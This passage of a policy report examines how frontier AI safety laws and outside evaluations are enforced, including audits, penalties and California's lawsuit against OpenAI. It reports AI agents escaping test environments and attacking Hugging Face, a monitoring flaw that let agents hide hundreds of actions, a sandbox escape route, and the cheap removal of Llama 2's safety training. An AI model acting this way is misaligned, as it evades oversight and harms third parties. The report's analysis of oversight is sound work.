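If the agent did deceive the company in this way, and the company discovers the deception at noon on 7 August, it has until noon on 10 August to tell New York and Illinois, and until 22 August to tell California. If somebody's life is in imminent danger, the company must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

By September the company has finished training a larger successor, and its engineers are using it to write software. The European Commission should already know about the successor, because the company has to notify it. The states should learn something about the risks from the next quarterly summary. The public gets no report until customers receive the model in December, when the company has to produce a new set of documents. The company also has to hire its first Illinois auditor during 2028, but the law sets no date for finishing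 the audit, so the public may not see the result until 2029.

### Models that only the developer's staff use

Kwon and Casper's paper is about those months between September and December. They argue that a model inside the company can be more dangerous than the version customers get later. Staff often use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It may be able to read the company's private code, start training runs and give instructions to other models. They also identify three gaps in the rules: unclear scope, assessments that cannot keep up with constant changes, and officials who do not know what companies are running.

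California and New York expect a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. The scope is uncertain partly because neither law defines "extensively", which might refer to the number of staff, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the output. Illinois lawmakers later used the same word without defining it.

European law is unclear for a different reason about models used only inside a company. The AI Act's duties for models begin when a provider places one on the market. According to the Act's preamble, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. Kwon and Casper think this brings most internal use within the law. But the preamble also excludes models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before release,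 and a developer whose model writes code for the next model could claim that exclusion. Kwon and Casper reply that speeding up commercial development is not scientific research under the Act. Their reading is reasonable, but no court has confirmed it.

In a hypothetical example of constant change, a company assesses a system in January, then trains it a little more every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, but the company never had to reassess it because the company judged each change too small to matter. The next quarterly summary describes the system as it was on one day, and the company may change it again the next morning. A company can also copy one assessed model into several variants and train each for a different job.

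An auditor could catch some of this by comparing the current system with the last one the company assessed, rather than with yesterday's. The EU Code comes closer to this than the state laws do, because it makes an update depend on whether the earlier safety argument still holds. However, the provider still decides when that argument no longer holds.

The third gap Kwon and Casper identify is in what officials can find out about unreleased models. When a company releases a model, users complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it, but nothing comparable happens while the model stays inside the company. The states receive summaries without the underlying test data and cannot technically verify what a company tells them. Kwon and Casper add that the AI Office gets the detailed Model Report only for models on the market, and mainly a general framework for the rest. This fits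 poorly with their own reading of the preamble, since a model that counts as being on the market should need a Model Report too. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, developers have a reason to prefer the reading that requires less paperwork.

The paper analyses legal texts and does not measure how often dangerous models fall outside the rules. The attack on Hugging Face six months later strengthened its argument. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI was testing the two models involved, one of which was unreleased.

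### Auditors under the Illinois law

The Illinois audit is the strongest answer so far to the complaint that nobody checks developers' summaries. From 2028, the developer must let the auditor see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls, and list the people who worked on the audit and their conflicts of interest.

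The auditor checks whether the company did what the law and its own framework require, and does not have to decide whether the model is safe. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass easily by following it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, distinguishes between assessments that confirm how a developer reached its conclusions and assessments that apply independent methods. Illinois requires only something like the first kind. The audit covers only the section of the law on frameworks, launch reports and internal use. Incident reporting falls under another section, so an auditor might check that the company has a procedure for handling incidents without checking that it reported each one to the state.

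The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. An auditor that wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient, and the law does not limit how long a developer can keep the same auditor. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state agency and the Attorney General also receive the redacted copy. If the developer redacts too much, officials may need a separate investigation to find out what was removed.

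Schweikert (2026), in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, reports that during debate on the bill, a representative of the industry coalition TechNet complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's House sponsor replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. Both may be right. An accountant can establish whether a company held a required review and recorded the result, but judging whether the review used good tests takes different skills, and auditors have no agreed standard to apply.

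### OpenAI's four embedded evaluators

Some outside assessors have started work before any law requires it. In September 2026, after Anthropic had promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, Sam Altman pledged that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that these efforts also support its commitments under the White House accord.

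In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi describes how much the agreements differ. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to test whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards for its actions. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Goodfire studies the calculations inside models and will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, so its job resembles contract work more than an audit.

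Independent assessors have much narrower access than OpenAI's employees. In an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that the industry has no standards yet for such work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company under independent investigation should not have the final say on what investigators examine.

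Some of the limits are easy to defend, because internal messages contain trade secrets and private remarks, and companies fear that evaluators will take what they learn to competitors. But an evaluator who sees only selected material cannot discover problems that the company has overlooked or would rather not show. None of the four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety rules, which is the question in the Illinois audit.

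Apollo has negotiated the clearest terms on publication. It will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it another way, but it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce cannot tell the public about its results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models outsiders have the least other information about.

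According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI gave its earlier outside testers either money or subsidised computing, and said that this never depended on the results. METR has generally refused payment from AI companies, though it accepts free access to their models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres check the government's classified tests under Executive Order 14409, because the centres' contracts restrict outside work and they do not depend on developers for money. The same centres could also do audits after release if a government paid for them.

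### Do the duties change what developers do?

A voluntary pilot provides the best evidence that outside assessment can change a company's conduct. Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine the software OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's programming agents to escape their security restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using them. OpenAI told them that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards.

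In three weeks, two people found serious problems in a system that OpenAI was already using. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive details. Other companies, whose systems may have similar flaws, could therefore learn less from the findings than OpenAI did.

Limited time also restricts what embedded assessors can find. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave three outside researchers two days on its premises to investigate, and later extended this to six days. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than human researchers' judgement. A yearly audit of a company that runs agents day and night would face the same problem on a larger scale.

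An assessor's doubts do not stop a release either. In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the list of past work in its *Scheming research*. Anthropic released the model anyway, and none of the four laws would have required it to wait.

These legal duties have a short record, and most of it is not public. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so it did not prevent the most serious known failure of a company's internal controls. The law may still have led companies to avoid other failures that nobody will hear about. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over its safety practices. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his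 office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Because the quarterly summaries are confidential, the public cannot tell whether they mentioned any of these cases before July. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and no court has ruled on the claims.

The lawsuit suggests how a document can affect a company's decisions. California is suing under its public nuisance and unfair competition laws, and argues in part that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). A published framework gives prosecutors detailed promises to compare with what the company did. SB 53 and the Illinois law also forbid materially false statements about how a developer follows its framework. Lawyers may respond by making frameworks vaguer,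 which an auditor could point out but not prevent.

Nobody appears to have counted how many launches or updates developers have delayed because of a required assessment. Regulators could collect this information by requiring each report to state what the company changed because of its findings. A single report of no changes would be unremarkable, but it would be suspicious if a company still reported none after ten releases.

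The timing of the reports probably matters more than their length. The EU Code requires a developer to finish an assessment before it adds web access, so the developer can still act on a bad result. The state laws let a developer publish its report at release, after it has made the decision, told its customers and reserved the computing power. Without creating an approval regime, a state could improve on this by requiring the report two weeks before release, giving officials and outside researchers time to object while the company could still change its plans.

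## Can the rules be enforced?

A developer that skips a required assessment reaches the market earlier than one that completes it. To remove that advantage, an authority has to notice the breach, prove it, have jurisdiction over the company and impose a penalty larger than the company's gain.

### Noticing a breach

Failure to publish a required document is the easiest breach to find. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and anyone can check a company's website for it. The European Commission sent one batch of its first enforcement letters to more than 30 companies that had published no summary and had not joined informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

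Officials have a much harder time seeing what happens inside a company, and they mostly learn about it from the company itself. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* indicates that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. The roughly 80 losses of control in California's lawsuit also come from OpenAI's own account to the state, and International Business Times UK stresses that nobody has confirmed them as separate cyberattacks.

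Relying on self-reporting can punish the more careful company. A developer that investigates its agents thoroughly and reports 80 incidents gives prosecutors evidence against itself, while one that keeps poor records has little to hand over. Legislators can reduce this problem by making concealment a separate offence with a heavier penalty than the incident.

Employees and customers are the main alternative source of information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. California protects some employees who report dangers, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's law. They also point out that the Blumenthal-Hawley bill would let officials demand a developer's code and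 weights, but officials would first have to know which developer to ask.

### Counting computation

The duties on frontier developers usually begin at a compute threshold, so an authority also has to find out who has crossed it. This is feasible as long as crossing it takes a very large data centre. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 chips for ninety days if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of a leading chip in 2023. Officials could find a project of that size by asking chip sellers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers.

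The search gets harder as training requires less compute. *Certified Safe* estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match the first model two years later with an eighth of the compute, using about 4,000 chips for ninety days or 1,000 chips for a year. Many more organisations can rent that much equipment. The run would also fall well below the threshold, so the rules would not require the developer to disclose it.

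Proving that a particular run crossed the threshold can also be difficult. Suppose a cloud company's records show that a developer rented 30,000 chips for ninety days, and that each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips rarely reach their maximum because they spend time waiting for data. If they averaged 30% of the maximum, the run used about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. If they averaged 45%, it used about 1.05 × 10²⁶, and the developer broke the law by not complying. The rental records would be the same in both cases, so officials would need the developer's own training logs. A statute could avoid the dispute by presuming a fixed rate, such as 50%, unless the developer produced logs showing a lower one.

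Cloud companies could report large rentals of computing power without waiting for an investigation. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report those that train large models with potentially dangerous uses. It had not finished the rule when the Biden administration ended a year later. Such a rule would not cover developers that own their data centres, as several of the largest do, though those companies are the easiest to identify.

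### Who can prove that a model is dangerous?

An authority can easily prove that a company failed to file a report. To prove that the company's safeguards were inadequate, it needs engineers who can test the model, and even skilled testers can miss dangers.

The US government has few such engineers. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported on 8 November that the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. The centre has no permanent head. One director left within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

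The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June that administration officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told it to stop while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. The centre continued to test models for the government. In August, members of Congress began to ask about the halt in publication, but the centre had not resumed publishing by November.

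Secrecy is less of a problem for the centre's advice to officials than for others who might enforce a rule. A state attorney general cannot cite an unpublished federal test, and an outside researcher cannot find the mistakes in it. The Federation of American Scientists makes a related criticism of the order's cyber tests, because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

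More money would not solve every problem. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made while booking it. A developer could also go to court to challenge the method of any test that counted against it.

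The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers, but it is also short of staff. Its unit for evaluating advanced models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and has to deal with developers whose safety teams may be larger. AI researcher Harshvardhan Pandit told ZDFheute (*Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz*) that the responsible department needs many more people and much more technical expertise.

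### The Commission's first four months

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, require corrections and impose fines. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that national authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on other AI systems, so how well those rules are enforced will depend on the country.

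The Commission sent its first formal written requests for information in the last week of August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates them to the 24th. Besides the letters about training data, the Commission asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation, and how they monitor models already on sale. It has not named the companies, but the news site Arab48 reports that some were Chinese.

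Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) explains that these requests come before any formal investigation. They do not mean that a company has broken the law, but they help the Commission prove violations. The Commission can fine a company for withholding information, giving misleading answers, or refusing access to its model, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company with something to hide must therefore either disclose it or commit an offence that is much easier to prove. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can conduct its own evaluation.

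In September, Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents. But ZDFheute reports that Brussels is not currently discussing such a step.

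The most important legal dispute so far is over whether the Act covers models that developers are still testing. In October the Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI about attacks by their agents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the dispute as the first test of enforcement. Most of those attacks began in test environments, and some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answers that the Commission will not apply the rules to testing itself, but considers that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

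That answer has practical appeal, because an attack does the same harm whether or not the model was on sale, but it is harder to defend legally. The duties apply to a provider that places a model on the market, and it is unclear whether an agent that breaks out of a laboratory meets that condition. The Commission could make a stronger case if the company was already selling another version of the same model. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also reports doubts among legal experts about how far the Commission's powers extend.

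The Commission appears not to have fined any provider under these powers yet. Cases usually take months or years, according to ZDFheute, and politics may slow them further. An EU official told the news agency AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States influences enforcement.

### Providers in other countries

Most leading developers are outside the EU. The AI Act still covers them if they offer a model there, and it requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint an EU representative. Large companies with European offices, customers and bank accounts cannot easily ignore a fine, but companies with none of these sometimes can.

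Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition to police forces, is the clearest example. Data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 for collecting photographs of people's faces without permission, and France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied. The Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The authorities apparently have not collected the fines.

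An authority that cannot reach the provider can pressure companies that carry its product. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the Chinese company had claimed that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but many people in Italy could still open the chatbot in a web browser. China also relies on app stores to keep out unfiled products. App stores are useful for controlling consumer phone apps, but they give authorities little control over a service that programmers use through a programming interface.

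Cloud companies matter more for those services. A court could order a cloud company with a local office to stop hosting an unlawful model, and the model's customers would lose access within hours. The provider could move to a host abroad, but it would need one with enough advanced chips. Payment companies and advertisers could also refuse to deal with the provider. Each of these measures would make an illegal service smaller and less reliable, but might not end it.

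Foreign governments can also obstruct a regulator. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited months for access to important models because of the temporary American export ban, ZDFheute reports, and an EU official conceded that this could happen again. The EU can fine a developer that refuses access, but it would be hard to punish one whose government had forbidden it to cooperate.

### Weights that people have already copied

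An authority loses most of its control over a model when the developer publishes the weights. It can order the developer to delete the official download and ask websites to remove other copies. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its page on Hugging Face, and other users soon uploaded copies to the same website. Runway acted voluntarily. A legal order would have removed more of the public copies, but it could not have deleted the files on people's own computers.

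Safeguards inside a model can also be removed once the model is published for download. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, using a single graphics chip and less than $200. A rule that requires a model to refuse certain requests therefore binds the developer who publishes it but not the people who download it.

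Officials keep some control over very large models because few users have the hardware to run them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a thousand gigabytes, so a user needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to run it at a reasonable speed. Most people would instead use a hosting company, which an authority can inspect or close. This would keep a dangerous model away from casual users but would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service or a rich criminal group. The protection will also weaken as smaller models improve.

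To prevent the worst dangers from open-weight models, an authority has to act before release, while the developer still holds the only copy. The developer is also most likely to obey at that stage, provided the authority has power in its country.

### What fine would change a company's mind?

The maximum penalties differ widely. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps penalties for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million cap applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois's penalties are on a similar scale.

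Whether such a fine deters a company depends on what it would lose by obeying. Suppose a firm has $40 billion in annual revenue, and a required assessment would delay its next launch by 30 days and cost it a tenth of that month's revenue. A month's revenue is about $3.33 billion, so the firm would save about $0.33 billion by not waiting. If it cares only about money, it will obey only when the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it is more than $0.33 billion.

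| Penalty | What this firm could pay | Chance of punishment needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| EU: 3% of turnover | $1.2 billion | About 28% |
| California: one violation | $1 million | Certain punishment would not be enough |
| New York: one repeat violation | $3 million | Certain punishment would not be enough |
| FRONTIER Act (bill): $10 million a day for 30 days | $300 million | Certain punishment would not be enough |
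| AI Kill Switch Act (bill): $20 million a day for 30 days | $600 million | About 56% |

A $1 million fine is 0.3% of what the firm saves, so California would have to prove more than 330 separate violations to cancel out the savings. The maximum European fine would deter the firm only if it expected regulators to catch and punish it more than about a quarter of the time.

The 28% figure is also optimistic, because it assumes the maximum fine. If the Commission imposed a fine of 1% of turnover, the chance of punishment would have to exceed 83%. Delay also weakens the threat. If the firm expected to pay three years later and discounted future money at 10% a year, a $1.2 billion fine would be worth about $0.9 billion when it made the decision, and the required chance of punishment would rise from 28% to 37%. However, a fast-growing company might face a larger fine by then, because the law bases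 fines on the previous year's turnover.

The result depends most on the cost of waiting. If the delay cost more than 36% of a month's revenue, the firm would save more than $1.2 billion by not waiting, and no European fine could deter it. If the firm could do most of the assessment while it was still training the model, waiting might cost almost nothing, and even a modest fine would deter it. A regulator can therefore improve compliance by responding faster as well as by raising fines.

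The example leaves out other reasons to obey. Customers may leave a company that has broken a safety law, insurers may raise their prices, and employees may resign. If a regulator can take the product off the market, the fine may be the smallest part of the punishment. If the EU earned the firm a fifth of its revenue, a 90-day withdrawal there would cost it about $2 billion, more than the largest possible fine. Withdrawal is therefore a strong threat, although officials might hesitate to use it against a product that European hospitals and businesses depend on.

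### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit shows that prosecutors can also seek penalties under older, general laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who sued on 16 November 2026, wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) and International Business Times UK.

At that rate, the state would need about 133,000 violations to reach the $0.33 billion in the example, but courts can reach high counts. In 2022 a California appeals court approved $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was only $1,250 per violation, but the court counted each misleading communication separately and reached roughly 240,000. If the state proves that OpenAI made misleading safety promises, a court could similarly count each time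 the company made one to a customer. It would be harder to reach such a number by counting attacks.

The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. This remedy removes the gain, whatever its size. But the state would have to show which profits came from careless testing, and OpenAI might have made nearly the same money with better safeguards.

A court order could matter more than the money. Engadget reports that the lawsuit would force OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its test environments. A company that disobeys a court order faces further penalties. A judge would then supervise technical safeguards that California's legislature did not specify in SB 53.

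Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped before the attack on Hugging Face, CBS News reports. The complaint also mentions non-public data that OpenAI's models took from Australian government websites in June. OpenAI says that since July it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions, according to the Associated Press. The state sent a subpoena in October and sued four months after the attack, which is quick for a case of this kind, but a trial could still be years away.

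### Do companies obey comparable rules?

AI laws are too new for good statistics on compliance, but New York City's law on hiring algorithms offers an early warning. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to choose job applicants have had to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The city can fine them up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

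*Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reports that 155 student investigators searched for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 4.6%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no automated tools. The law also covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was not covered by it, which is why the researchers call the result "null compliance".

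The city did little to find out. An audit by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years, probably because applicants seldom know that software has rejected them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

Large fines don't help if nobody imposes them. A 2007 US law requires the organisers of many clinical trials to publish their results within a year, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that of 4,209 trials due to report, only 41% had done so on time and 64% had done so at all. The FDA had not fined anyone, although a public register showed which trials were late. Companies complied better than universities, perhaps because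 they had staff for such paperwork, and the largest AI developers would have such staff too.

Inspection can help enforce rules. California randomly selects some workplaces in dangerous industries for safety inspections. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the researchers found no loss of jobs or sales. Because the selection was random, the study is unusually good evidence that inspection itself changes what companies do. An AI regulator could choose which model releases to examine in the same way, although an AI company's safeguards are harder to inspect than a factory's machine guards.

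Voluntary promises have a mixed record. In 2025, researchers scored 16 AI companies on their voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. On average, they found public evidence for only about half of what each company had promised. They found the least evidence for protecting model weights against theft. The scores measure only publicly visible compliance, and companies may do more than they disclose, particularly on security.

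These cases involve different industries and smaller companies, and none gives a compliance rate for frontier developers. Across the cases, compliance was poor where the authority waited for complaints or did not use its penalties.

### Which instruments are easiest to enforce?

The table compares the instruments when they apply to a large developer with staff and assets in the country.

| Instrument | Can officials notice a breach? | Can they prove it? | Main weakness |
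|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of companies | Usually, for well-known companies | Easily | An unregistered company may face only a small fine |
| Notification of models | Only if they learn about the training run | With training logs | Cheaper training and disputed compute totals |
| Approval before release | Quickly, for a public launch | Easily, if the model has no approval | Misleading test results and secret internal use |
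| Limits on tool access | Rarely, without traffic records | With those records | Customers can connect their own tools |
| Continuing assessment | Easily if a report is missing, rarely if it is poor | With expert testing | Vague standards and dependence on the developer |
| Order to withdraw a model | Quickly, if the model is still online | Easily | Comes too late for published weights |

Approval is easier to enforce than its critics sometimes suggest, at least for hosted products, because an official only has to prove that the public can use an unapproved model, not that the model is dangerous. The approval decision itself is harder, since an applicant may present weak evidence or release a different model from the one that officials tested.

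Registration costs the least to enforce, but it also does the least to change how a company behaves. A continuing duty to assess risk can change much more, but companies that all report on time may do very different work, and only an expert with access to the model can tell the difference. A testing centre that is small or barred from publishing therefore weakens these duties more than the other rules. Random inspections would help, because developers would have to prepare every assessment as if someone might repeat it.

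An order to withdraw a hosted model is easy to check and hard to evade, as the shutdown of Fable 5 showed in June. The company has to provide the least evidence of compliance, but the government needs the most knowledge, because it has to recognise the danger before issuing the order.

Every instrument in the table is weaker against a foreign developer with no local assets, and registration and continuing assessment become almost voluntary. Officials can still block the developer's app or order local cloud companies not to host its model. If the developer has published the model's weights, officials can pursue people who misuse the model but have no practical way to withdraw it.
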